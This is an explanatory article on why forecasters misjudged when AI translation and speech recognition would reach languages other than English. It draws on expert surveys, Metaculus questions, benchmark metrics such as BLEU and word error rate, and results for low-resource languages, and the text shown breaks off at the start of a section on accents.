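# Why forecasters misjudged when AI capabilities would reach languages other than English

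## Languages, forecasts and how to date the arrival of an ability

AI forecasting means estimating when computer systems will be able to do particular tasks, such as translating a news article, transcribing a phone call or writing a school essay. Forecasters call each such task a milestone. Some predict a single date for it, while others give a probability for each of several years. Researchers asked their colleagues for such forecasts in four large surveys between 2016 and 2023, and users of forecasting websites continually make similar ones.

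Many milestones involve language. AI systems learn a language from text, recorded speech and human translations, and English has far more of these than any other language. A system may therefore do a task well in English years before it can in Urdu, though the gap may be small if it can apply what it learned from English. A forecast with one date for "translation" or "transcription" is incomplete without the languages it covers.

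### How digital text spreads over languages

The reference work Ethnologue lists more than 7,000 living languages, according to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026). A language counts as living while people use it or a community still identifies with it, even if nobody speaks it as a first language.

Very few languages have much presence online. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) compares two measurements of English's share of the web from July 2026. English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in that month's release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models. It was the language of 49.6% of the websites counted by W3Techs, a company that surveys web technology. The percentages differ partly because one counts pages and the other counts websites, and neither counts words. The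 W3Techs figure stayed between 49.2% and 49.7% from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the company's *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*.

Such counts leave out most languages. The software that labels pages for Common Crawl recognises 160 languages, so it cannot correctly label a page in any other. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on their presence in text collections, language models, benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule), translated text, grammars and dictionaries. About 74% scored below 10, including 3,609 that scored zero, and only 2.4% scored above 50. The index credits a language for being listed, regardless of how much material there is or how good it is, so it probably overstates the position of small languages.

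Languages with more speakers tend to have more text, but only loosely, and there are enormous exceptions. Massoud and Ahmadi found a rank correlation of 0.456 between number of speakers and score, where 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly and 0 that they are unrelated. German and Urdu have almost the same number of native speakers, 76 and 78 million according to *MuBench* (2025), a multilingual benchmark. Yet German made up 5.21% of the text in sampled Common Crawl releases and Urdu 0.04%, a ratio of about 130 to 1. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) lists Polish with 40 million speakers and 2.04% of Common Crawl, and Arabic with 370 million speakers and 0.65%.

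The reasons vary by language. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, but the Philippine internet runs largely in English, as Burkert and colleagues point out. Basque and Welsh score far above what their size would suggest because institutions and volunteers have built resources for them. Malay scores only 24, partly because most researchers file data from the wider Malay-Indonesian family under the code for Indonesian, which ranks eleventh in the world. Income matters too. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, languages of low- and middle-income countries have little text online even where they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, contrast Javanese (69 million speakers, little digital content) with Icelandic (320,000 speakers, a lot), and trace the pattern to colonial history. The under-represented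 languages in their data do cluster in formerly colonised regions, which is consistent with their explanation but does not separate the effect of colonial policy from that of present-day poverty.

A language is high-resource if it has much digital text, speech and test material, and low-resource if it has little, however many people speak it. Researchers have proposed finer scales. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi et al., 2020) sorts languages into six classes by how much labelled data (text to which people have added the answers a system should learn) and unlabelled data each one has. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) describes another scale, based on the tools people can use, which runs from "still" (no sign of digital support) through "emerging", "ascending" and "vital" to "thriving", where a language has everything up to virtual assistants.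 Khanna and Li cite one count in which only 33 languages have full digital support.

Researchers use "low-resource" loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi found the label, or a similar one, applied to 1,073 languages in the titles and abstracts of research papers. These languages ranged from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. Persian, for example, has plenty of text for training a model, with 72.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in one collection alone, but Mortazavi and colleagues found that labelled data for specialist fields remain scarce. A forecaster who treats Persian as low-resource will probably be too pessimistic about fluent writing, but that pessimism might be justified for tasks such as analysing clinical notes.

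### Who made the forecasts, and how

Most of the dated predictions come from four surveys of machine-learning researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, from 2016. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a similar population in 2019. They also recontacted the 2016 respondents and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the other two surveys, one from 2022 and a much larger one from 2023.

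| Survey | Whom the organisers contacted | Replies | What respondents dated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences | 352 (21%) | when a task becomes feasible |
| 2019 | 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML conferences | 524 (20%), of which 296 entered the forecasts | when a task is achieved and made public |
| 2022 | half of the authors from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences | 738 (17%) | when a task becomes feasible |
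| 2023 | authors from six leading venues in 2022 | 2,778 (15%) | when a task becomes feasible |

Fewer people estimated each date than the survey totals suggest, because each respondent was asked about only a few milestones. In 2016 some milestones had as few as 24 answers, and in 2023 each had about 250.

A task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it within a year of choosing to try, and respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. Zhang and colleagues changed this to "achieved and made public" so that an outsider could check whether the event had happened. The date a task becomes feasible and the date it is publicly achieved may be close together for English, since several companies compete to be first, but they can be far apart for a small language. A rich laboratory could perhaps build a good Javanese speech recogniser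 in a year by paying speakers for recordings. If no laboratory tries, the task can be feasible for years without such a system existing.

The organisers also put their questions in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents said in how many years the chance of the milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would happen within, for instance, 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers to both forms are points on the same curve, so they should give the same dates, but in every survey the fixed-years framing produced later ones. In the 2023 survey, respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups because nobody knows which framing gives better forecasts.

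To get one date per milestone, they fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and read off the year in which the average crossed 50%. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve but took the median of the curve parameters across respondents, which gives less weight to extreme answers. For the milestone just described, the 2016 answers give 2061 by averaging and 2058 by the median method. Dates published from these surveys are therefore rough summaries of opinion, and we can learn little from a miss of two or three years on a single milestone.

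Of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, only the translation items specify which languages count, and the broadest of these covers "most popular languages", with Czech, Chinese and Arabic as examples of difficult ones. The transcription item mentions accents and background noise but no language, and the essay item specifies a high-school history class but no language. A few items imply English through their setting, such as a novel that makes the *New York Times* best-seller list. The respondents were fairly international, with about 31% having taken their first degree in Asia, 27% in Europe and 25% in North America. So the lack of attention to other languages seems to come more from the questions than from the respondents' backgrounds.

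On Metaculus, one of the largest forecasting sites, users post a probability or a date for a question and can revise it whenever news arrives, and the site combines their answers. Grace and colleagues mention that the median Metaculus forecast for human-level AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Each question has a resolution criterion, a written rule for deciding whether and when the event has happened, which makes the forecasts much easier to score than those in the surveys. But if the rule names an English test, the question is about English, whatever its title suggests.

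People who build technology for small languages have made predictions too, though rarely with dates. The best known is by the linguist András Kornai, who estimated in 2013 that only about 5% of the world's languages would achieve real vitality online. Khanna and Li, who cite him, warn that AI will probably speed up the decline of endangered languages if development continues as it is now. Both predictions concern what speakers will do with their languages. A machine could learn to translate a language after its speakers had stopped writing it online, so neither prediction can be used as a forecast of AI abilities.

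### Language gap and language lag

Suppose that a benchmark exists in English and in some other language *l*. Let S_en(t) be the best score that any model has reached in English by time t, and S_l(t) the best score in language *l* by the same time. The language gap is the difference in points:

gap(t) = S_en(t) − S_l(t)

The language lag is a length of time:

lag(t) = t − t′, where S_en(t′) = S_l(t)

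To find the lag, look up the date t′ at which the best English score stood where the score in *l* stands now, and count the time since then. The speed of progress in English connects the two measures. If English gained r points a year on average between t′ and t, the gap equals r times the lag, and so

lag = gap / r

The following numbers are invented. English improves by 20 points a year at first. Language *l* is 10 points behind, so its lag is 10/20 of a year, or six months. Later, models come close to the maximum score and English improves by only 2 points a year. Language *l* is now 4 points behind, and its lag is 4/2, or two years. One possible course of events that fits these figures runs as follows:

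| Year (invented) | Best English score | Best score in *l* | Gap | When English had that score | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 80 | 70 | 10 points | year 1 | 6 months |
| 5 | 96 | 92 | 4 points | year 3 | 2 years |

The gap has shrunk by more than half while the lag has quadrupled. Between the two dates language *l* gained 22 points in three and a half years, about 6 a year. English gained only 16 points over the same period, so *l* was catching up in points. But English had taken only two years to go from 70 to 92, at 11 points a year. In general, the gap shrinks when *l* improves faster than English does over the same period, and the lag grows when *l* improves more slowly than English did at the same scores. Near the top of a benchmark, both conditions are often true at once.

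The gap is the useful measure for someone choosing a model for a Tamil help desk today, but dating the arrival of an ability requires the lag, which may not stay constant. At year 1.5 in the example, a forecaster might have reasoned that *l* was six months behind and would therefore reach 80 points at year 2. If *l* improved at an even pace, it reached 80 points at about year 3.1.

The lag is also the less reliable of the two measures. An error of one point in the score of *l* shifts it by about two and a half weeks if English scores are rising by 20 points a year, but by six months if they are rising by 2 points a year. The lag cannot be calculated when a benchmark is so new that even its earliest English score is higher than the current score in *l*. Both measures assume that the English and *l* versions of the test are equally hard, which is often doubtful.

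### Three kinds of error

Forecasters have put dates both too late and too early. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would beat professional game testers at all Atari video games by late 2033, but in March 2020 DeepMind published a system that met the human benchmark. The same respondents expected AI to beat the best human players of *Angry Birds* by about mid-2020, but it had still not done so at the start of 2022. Neither case involves language, so a missed date for translation or speech may have causes other than neglect of other languages.

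Even if forecasters are perfectly calibrated, half of their 50% dates should turn out too early, so the fair test is a whole set of dates. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 answers implied about four milestones would be achieved by January 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven, and counted two that had been achieved.

A single forecast date can be too late for one language and too early for another. In an invented example, a forecast says that AI will transcribe speech as well as people do by 2024, and AI reaches that level in English in 2022 and in Amharic in 2027. The forecast is two years too late for English and three years too early for Amharic. Anyone who scores it only on English will conclude that researchers underestimate progress.

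The remaining kind of error is to have no forecast at all, which is normal for most of the world's languages. None of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey names an existing low-resource language. This is the fault of the people who choose the questions rather than the respondents, and it never appears in a scorecard because there is no forecast date to compare with the outcome. A school system or hospital that has to plan for Javanese or Dzongkha will still borrow a date, usually the one for English.

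## Translation: what was predicted and what happened

The 2016 survey included three translation milestones. The simplest, the amateur milestone, was for AI to translate about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but has no translation skills, across most kinds of text and "most popular languages". Grace and colleagues collected 42 answers, which together gave AI an even chance of reaching this milestone within eight years, by mid-2024.

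The other two concern languages that are new to the system. In one, a system has to translate speech in a new language after learning from unlimited films with subtitles in that language, plus the usual training data for other languages. The combined estimate from 38 answers was ten years, or mid-2026. In the other, a system has to translate a text from a newly discovered language into English as well as a team of human experts, after learning from a single document in both languages, like the Rosetta Stone. The combined estimate from 35 answers was 16.6 years, or about the start of 2033.

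The survey's translation question was about AI roughly matching an untrained bilingual person in popular languages, but the 2017 paper on the survey made the milestone sound harder. Its abstract lists "translating languages (by 2024)" among the activities in which researchers expect AI to outperform humans, and the caption of its main chart describes every milestone shown as expert or professional performance. Someone who read only the abstract and the chart would conclude that researchers expected AI to beat professional translators in any language by 2024.

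Even in the full wording, "most popular languages" could mean the majority of popular languages or the few most popular ones. Czech, one of the examples, has only about ten million speakers, so the organisers probably had a fairly long list in mind. But even if the phrase includes Javanese or Amharic because of their speaker numbers alone, it doesn't specify how many such languages have to pass.

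### How the dates moved

The people behind the 2024 date also disagreed a lot. Zhang and colleagues report that 26 of those who answered in 2016 gave the number of years until an even chance. Their median was 7 years, the middle half of their answers ran from 5 to 12, and the longest was 40. The other 16 gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median reached 50% only at ten years. So the median forecast was 2023 or 2026, depending on how the organisers put the question.

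The 2019 survey kept the amateur milestone and dropped the two about new languages. The milestone's wording was slightly stricter, changing from "about as good as" an untrained bilingual in 2016 to "as well as" one, and the achievement now had to be made public. Among the 19 new respondents who named a year, the median was late 2024, five years away. The 13 who gave probabilities were less confident, with a median of 30% within five years and 80% within ten.

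Nine people named a year in both surveys. Their median forecast was 2021 (5 years away) in the 2016 survey and 2029 (10 years away) in the 2019 survey. The stricter wording in 2019 may explain some of this eight-year shift, though the new respondents saw the same wording and still said 2024. With nine people, one or two changes of mind can shift a median by years, so I would not read the later date as a judgment on the translation systems of the time.

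The 2022 and 2023 surveys returned to the 2016 wording and to all three milestones. In October 2023, respondents gave each milestone an even chance of being feasible within ten years. All three dates were earlier than in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that, among respondents who named a year, the average answer (excluding extreme ones) fell by 2.5 to 2.7 years for each milestone, but the change was clearly larger than chance would produce only for the subtitles milestone.

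Compared with 2016, however, forecasts had moved later for 15 of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues tracked across the surveys. The amateur milestone was almost certainly one of the 15, because respondents in October 2023 would have had to place it less than a year away to keep its old date of mid-2024.

### A BLEU score in place of a translator

In August 2017 a Metaculus user proposed a more exact test, *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"* (2017). The question's full title sets the standard at the level of professional human translators, but its resolution criterion requires only a research paper, with no translators involved, reporting an English-to-French system with a BLEU score of 45 on a test comparable to earlier ones.

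BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, measures how many word sequences a machine translation shares with a human reference translation:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine's output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄. B penalizes output that is shorter than the reference, and equals 1 otherwise.

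Suppose the reference translation is "The minister resigned on Monday after a long dispute". A system that writes "Sunday" instead of "Monday" but gets everything else right matches 8 of 9 words, 6 of 8 word pairs, 4 of 7 three-word sequences and 2 of 6 four-word sequences, for a BLEU score of about 60. Another system writes "The minister stepped down on Monday following a lengthy dispute". This is a good translation, but it scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers calculate BLEU over thousands of sentences, where such accidents partly average out, but the score still measures shared wording rather than correct meaning.

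BLEU is useful for comparing similar systems on the same test set, scored with the same software. No fixed score corresponds to professional quality, because two professionals will word the same text differently and the score depends on whose version is the reference. Scores also can't be compared across languages. Finnish and Turkish use word endings to express what French expresses in separate words, so one wrong ending makes the whole word count as wrong.

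The question's author assumed that a score of 50 was comparable to professional translation. The best English–French score at the time was 40.56, so the author chose 45, roughly the midpoint. Even if that assumption was correct, a system that scored 45 would have closed only about half the gap to professional quality.

The 160 forecasters gave a median date of January 2021, with the middle half of their forecast running from August 2019 to August 2023. Metaculus resolved the question on 2 October 2018, two years and four months before the median and more than ten months before the start of that range. Forecasters had expected a gain of 4.4 points to take about three and a half years, but it took 14 months.

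Edunov, Ott and colleagues had reported a score of 45.6 in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018). They took French text that had no English version, used a machine to translate it into English, and trained their system on the resulting pairs. The paper also gives the same translations a score of 43.8 under a standardised way of counting. The higher figure is the one comparable with the earlier 40.56, but the choice of counting method changed the score by 1.8 points, while the system passed 45 by only 0.6.

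The forecasters underestimated the speed of progress here, but neglect of other languages had nothing to do with it, since the question was about one of the best-resourced language pairs in the world. The method that beat their forecast also requires a great deal of text in the target language, so the French result would have given a forecaster little reason to move the date for a low-resource language two years earlier.

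### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, Microsoft claimed that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. For *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan and colleagues asked bilingual assessors to score translated sentences one at a time. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and those of human translators. By this definition, the system matched professional translations. It also scored significantly better than crowdsourced translations by non-professionals.

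Two groups re-examined the claim within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed professional translators both single sentences and whole documents. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole documents. This makes sense, because a sentence can read well alone but use a different name for a company than the previous sentence did.

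In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues examined where the test sentences came from. Part of the "Chinese" text had been translated from English. Such text tends to be simpler and closer to English in structure, so it is easier to translate back. When the researchers kept only text first written in Chinese, they found evidence that the machine had not reached human parity. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human and machine translations apart.

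These objections are strong against the claim about professionals but weaker against the comparison with non-professionals, which is the one that matters for the amateur milestone. A system may well have reached the amateur standard for translating news from Chinese into English in 2018, six years before the date the survey predicted. But the milestone requires that standard for most types of text and many languages, and a result for news in one direction between two languages can't show that it was met.

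### Widely spoken languages since 2022

Large language models, which learn from general text and can translate without being built for it, changed the field soon afterwards. Metaculus' *Will large language models become the state of the art* (2023) asked whether they would lead machine translation by the end of that year. The question opened in September, and by the time it closed, 45 forecasters put the chance at 98%. It resolved as yes in December. The horizon was so short that forecasters were judging the current state of the field more than predicting its future.

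The answer also depends on which languages are tested. Robinson and colleagues tested ChatGPT, the best-known language model, on about 200 languages for *ChatGPT MT: Competitive for High- (but not Low-) Resource Languages* (2023). It did worse than a conventional translation system in 84.1% of them, in the same year that language models became the state of the art by the question's rule.

The main regular comparison of translation systems is the shared task at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, in which human assessors judge translations of new texts. In 2024 the task covered 11 language pairs, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the leading group in nine of them. The organisers subtitled their report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". In 2025 they offered 30 pairs, chose difficult texts because the older test sets had become too easy, and had human assessors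 judge about half of the pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led in most of the pairs they assessed.

Google researchers extended the 2024 test to 55 languages and dialects in *WMT24++* (2025), and language models came first in all of them. The researchers used automatic scores, which can be used to rank systems but not to establish that the best one translates as well as a person.

None of these tests compares machines with untrained bilinguals, so the amateur milestone cannot be clearly resolved. Two people who scored the 2016 forecasts in early 2023 disagreed about it. One counted it as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT, while the other counted it as unmet, partly because three bilingual friends thought they could translate web pages better than AI. A third person reported that AI usually translated between English and Italian better than they did, but struggled with idioms. This evidence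 is all anecdotal, and nobody in the exchange had checked a range of languages.

For widely spoken languages, 2023 or 2024 seems a reasonable date for the amateur milestone. By then the best models' translations were competitive with professional ones across several types of text, which is a higher standard than matching an untrained bilingual. Under the survey's definition, a task counts as feasible up to a year before a system appears, so the 2016 forecast of mid-2024 was either about right or up to two years too late.

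### Low-resource languages

The largest single advance in coverage came in July 2022, when Meta released a system for 200 languages. *No Language Left Behind* (NLLB Team, 2022) reports BLEU scores 44% higher on average than those of the previous best systems. Because this gain is relative, it could describe a rise from 10 to 14.4 or from 30 to 43.2, and a system scoring 14.4 would still produce text that readers can barely use. The figure shows that low-resource translation was improving quickly, but not how close it had come to a bilingual person's work.

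Machine translation still covered only a small share of the world's languages in 2024, the date given in the 2016 forecast. In June of that year, Google added 110 languages to Google Translate, bringing the total to 243, less than 4% of living languages. Anyone who had applied the 2024 date to a language outside that list would have been too optimistic, though nobody can yet calculate by how many years.

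A system usually translates better from a low-resource language into English than in the other direction, because it only has to interpret the low-resource language and it writes English well. A clinic may therefore be able to use machine translation to read a patient's message some years before it can safely use it to send back instructions. A forecast that gives a single date for translation between English and such a language will be wrong for at least one direction.

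### Languages new to the system

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023) is the closest thing to a trial of the Rosetta Stone milestone. Tanzer and colleagues tested language models on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. They gave the models a linguist's grammar, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. For comparison, one person learned the language from the same materials. The researchers scored the translations with chrF, which resembles BLEU but counts shared sequences of characters.

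| Direction | Best model, 2023 | Human learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kalamang to English | 44.7 | 51.6 |
| English to Kalamang | 45.8 | 57.0 |

In February 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole grammar at once, translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

The Kalamang test is easier than the milestone in two respects. It provides a grammar book, while the milestone allows only one bilingual document, and it compares the model with one learner rather than a team of experts. The first difference may matter less than it seems. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) found that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated examples, which the milestone also provides, and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. The Kalamang results therefore suggest that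 the 2033 forecast is more likely to be too late than too early, though the comparison with a team of experts remains untested.

The subtitles milestone was forecast for mid-2026, but it is hard to say what would count as meeting it. The description sets no standard of quality and doesn't specify whether the actors in the films speak the new language or only the subtitles are in it, which are very different learning problems. Above all, it assumes an unlimited supply of films, which no low-resource language has. A success would therefore show that the method works but would not bring translation to any language that lacks it.

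### Forecasts and outcomes

Except in the last row, the dates below are those by which forecasters gave a milestone an even chance of being reached. The outcomes for the amateur milestone are judgements, for the reasons given above.

| Forecast | Languages covered | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 survey, amateur milestone: mid-2024 | "most popular languages" | probably met in 2023 or 2024 | none, or up to two years too late |
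| The same date, borrowed for low-resource languages | none specified | not met for most languages by 2024 | too early, size unknown |
| 2019 survey, new respondents, amateur milestone: late 2024 | popular languages | probably met in 2023 or 2024 | none, or about a year too late |
| 2019 survey, nine recontacted respondents: 2029 | popular languages | probably met in 2023 or 2024 | five or six years too late |
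| 2016 survey, speech from subtitled films: mid-2026 | any new language with unlimited films | no agreed standard | cannot be scored |
| 2016 survey, one bilingual document: early 2033 | a newly discovered language, into English | not yet due; partial evidence from Kalamang | open |
| 2017 question, BLEU score of 45: January 2021 | English to French | October 2018 | two years and four months too late |
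| 2023 question, language models lead translation: 98% | none named in the title | yes, December 2023 | none |

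## Speech recognition: what was predicted and what happened

The speech milestone in the 2016 survey was for AI to transcribe people with various accents, in a noisy place, as well as a typical person can. The wording did not specify a language. Grace and colleagues combined 33 answers into a forecast that AI had a 50% chance of reaching the milestone within 7.8 years, or by early 2024.

The 2019 survey repeated the question but added the condition that the achievement be public. Zhang and colleagues report the median answers to both surveys, with separate figures for people who named a year and people who gave probabilities.

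| Respondents | Years until an even chance | Probability for fixed years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 10 years, or mid-2026 (17 people) | 70% within ten years (16 people) |
| 2019, new | 5 years, or late 2024 (19 people) | 40% within five years, 80% within ten (11 people) |
| 2019, recontacted | 7 years, or late 2026 (5 people) | 90% within five years (1 person) |

People who give probabilities usually predict later dates than people who name a year, but in 2016 they predicted earlier ones. The combined date of early 2024 is therefore more than two years earlier than the median of those who named a year. The five recontacted people who named a year in 2019 answered 5, 7, 7, 10 and 50 years, so their median of 7 reflects little more than three similar answers.

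Respondents to the October 2023 survey still expected to wait. Grace and colleagues report that among those who named a year, the average answer, excluding extreme ones, was 2.7 years earlier than in 2022, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 4.4 years. The combined date was almost certainly still later than the 2016 survey's forecast of early 2024, which was by then less than six months away. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so the later date was mostly not a result of people changing their minds.

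Asking "how many years until" a task is done also suggests that it hasn't been done yet. Speech researchers have their own survey that avoids this. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) reports that participants at a speech recognition workshop have estimated dates for a list of scenarios every six years since 1997, and that they may choose a year in the past.

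### How researchers count errors

The usual measure is word error rate. Researchers line up the system's transcript with one written by a person, then count the words that the system substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). They divide the total by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "the clinic opens at nine on Friday morning", and the system writes "the clinic opened at nine Friday this morning". It substituted "opened" for "opens", deleted "on" and inserted "this". That is three errors for eight spoken words, a word error rate of 37.5%, although most readers would still turn up at the right time. If the system's only error had been writing "five" for "nine", the rate would be 12.5%, but readers would turn up at the wrong time.

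Written Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao and Burmese put no spaces between words, so two careful people may divide the same sentence into different numbers of words. For these languages, researchers count wrong characters instead of wrong words, which gives the character error rate. This measure also helps with languages that have long words. If a system drops the last letter of the Turkish word "evlerimizden" ("from our houses"), it writes "in our houses". The only word is wrong, but only one of its twelve characters is. Character error rates therefore tend to be much lower than word error rates for the same transcript, and the two should not be compared.

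### English

Four months after the 2016 survey closed, Microsoft researchers reported that their system had matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls between strangers. Xiong and colleagues gave a word error rate of 5.9% for both the system and the transcribers in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). A few months later, IBM researchers measured the human rate again with a more careful transcription process and got 5.1%, while their own system had an error rate of 5.5% (Saon and colleagues, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, 2017). The measured human error rate therefore varied by almost a percentage point depending on who did the transcribing.

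These were fairly clear recordings of mostly American speakers, so neither result meets the milestone. Accents and dialects remained a serious problem for years. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' systems on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Even a forecaster considering only English would have needed to ask which speakers the milestone covered.

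Most later judgements rest on Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford et al., 2022) compared Whisper with five professional transcription services on 25 English recordings, including broadcasts, phone calls and meetings. The four services that used only people did better than Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and the fifth, whose transcribers had computer assistance, did better by 1.15 points.

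Five months later, Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 forecasts and counted the transcription milestone as met. He reasoned from this comparison that if Whisper is nearly as good as professionals, it is probably better than a typical person. Another scorer had planned to count the milestone as unmet because the best human transcribers were still ahead, but withdrew the objection after rereading the wording, which specifies only a typical human.

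A second, stronger objection is that Whisper may do worse than people on noisy or accented speech. Someone else in the exchange tried it on one noisy recording with accented speech and thought the result was slightly worse than a typical person's. In OpenAI's own tests, Whisper's word error rate rose from 2.7% on clearly read audiobooks to 16.2% on interviews with speakers of African American English, 25.5% on recordings of dinner parties and 36.4% on meetings recorded by a distant microphone. People also make more errors in such conditions, but the paper doesn't measure how many, so these figures don't show whether Whisper does worse than people. Still, because its error rate varies so much between kinds of recording, a comparison on 25 mixed recordings is weak evidence about noisy rooms.

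If Whisper counts, the combined 2016 forecast of early 2024 was about a year and a half too late for English, or up to two and a half years too late under the survey's definition of "feasible". The median answer among people who named a year was 2026, which was at least three and a half years too late. Someone who also requires the system to work in noisy rooms would put the arrival later and could reasonably call the combined forecast about right.

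Levermore's evidence was all in English. The milestone names no language, so English evidence is acceptable, but someone could equally demand evidence in Hindi or Amharic.

### Training audio and error rates

Whisper was trained on very unequal amounts of transcribed speech in 97 languages. English had about 438,000 hours, Spanish 11,100 and Welsh 73. Hindi had 12 hours, though it has several hundred million more speakers than Welsh.

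Radford and colleagues compared these amounts with Whisper's error rates on FLEURS, a benchmark in which people read out sentences translated from English. They found that the error rate halves for every sixteenfold increase in transcribed audio. As a formula, with *h* for the hours of training audio in a language and *c* for a constant that is the same for every language,

WER ≈ c / h^(1/4)

because the fourth root of 16 is 2. According to this relation, Whisper would have needed 16 × 12 = 192 hours of Hindi to halve its Hindi error rate, and 3,072 hours to halve it again. Spanish had 925 times as much audio as Hindi, so the formula predicts a Hindi error rate about five and a half times the Spanish one.

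For a language that already has thousands of hours of transcribed speech, halving the error rate again takes tens of thousands more. The prospects are better for Hindi, which needs 180 hours, an amount a rich company could pay to have transcribed in a few weeks.

Hours of audio account for 83% of the variation in error rates between languages when both are measured on a logarithmic scale. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean are among the languages with many more errors than expected from their hours of audio. Radford and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: these languages are distant from the European ones that dominate the training data, Whisper's method of splitting text into pieces suits their scripts badly, or their transcripts are of lower quality. They didn't test which of these is responsible.

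Forecasters should also be careful about using the formula to predict when one language will improve, because it compares many languages in a single system at a single time. Using it to predict progress in Hindi assumes that nobody will find a way to learn more from the same 12 hours. Somebody found one within a year.

### From about 100 languages to 1,600

In May 2023 Meta released Massively Multilingual Speech, which transcribes speech in 1,107 languages (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, 2023). The system first learned the general patterns of speech from untranscribed audio, which is much easier to find than transcribed audio. It then learned to transcribe, largely from recordings of people reading the New Testament, which exists in a huge number of languages.

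On 54 languages in the FLEURS benchmark, Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) system made fewer than half as many word errors as Whisper, although it was trained on only a small fraction as much transcribed audio. When Meta expanded the system from 61 languages to 1,107, its character error rate rose by only about 0.4 percentage points. A forecaster who had extrapolated in 2022 from the hours of transcribed audio used to train Whisper would have been far too pessimistic about these languages.

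However, people reading scripture aloud speak clearly, in complete sentences and usually in a quiet studio. For many of the 1,107 languages, similar readings were also the only available test material. The results show that the system can transcribe careful reading, which is much easier to transcribe than accented speech in a noisy place.

Meta's next system, Omnilingual ASR, appeared in November 2025 and covers more than 1,600 languages, about 500 of which no speech recogniser had supported before. Part of its training data came from native speakers whom local organisations recruited and paid to speak freely, so it relies less on scripture. Meta set a threshold of a 10% character error rate, and the largest version did better than this in 78% of the languages. The result depended heavily on the amount of audio:

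| Transcribed training audio | Languages below 10% character error rate |
| --- | --- |
| at least 10 hours | 95% |
| less than 10 hours | 36% |
| all supported languages | 78% |

The 78% is roughly 1,250 languages, less than a fifth of the world's living languages. Still, no earlier system came close to this, and ten hours of transcribed speech is a modest requirement.

A 10% character error rate is a less strict threshold than it sounds. In a language whose words average five letters, it means that about 10% of words are wrong if the errors all fall in the same few words. If the errors are spread evenly, the chance that all five letters are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about 41% of words contain an error. Real systems fall somewhere in between. A transcript near the threshold might be good enough for searching a radio archive, but few courts or hospitals would accept it.

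Users can also extend Omnilingual ASR to a language outside its list by giving it a few transcribed recordings. Meta estimates that this could work for more than 5,400 languages, though less accurately than for those in the training data. Because the estimate describes where the method could be tried, forecasters shouldn't count it as 5,400 languages that already have speech recognition.

### Conversation, accents and mixed languages

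Most of the figures above come from the developers, and much of the test speech is read aloud. Tests by people who work with African and South Asian languages show worse results.

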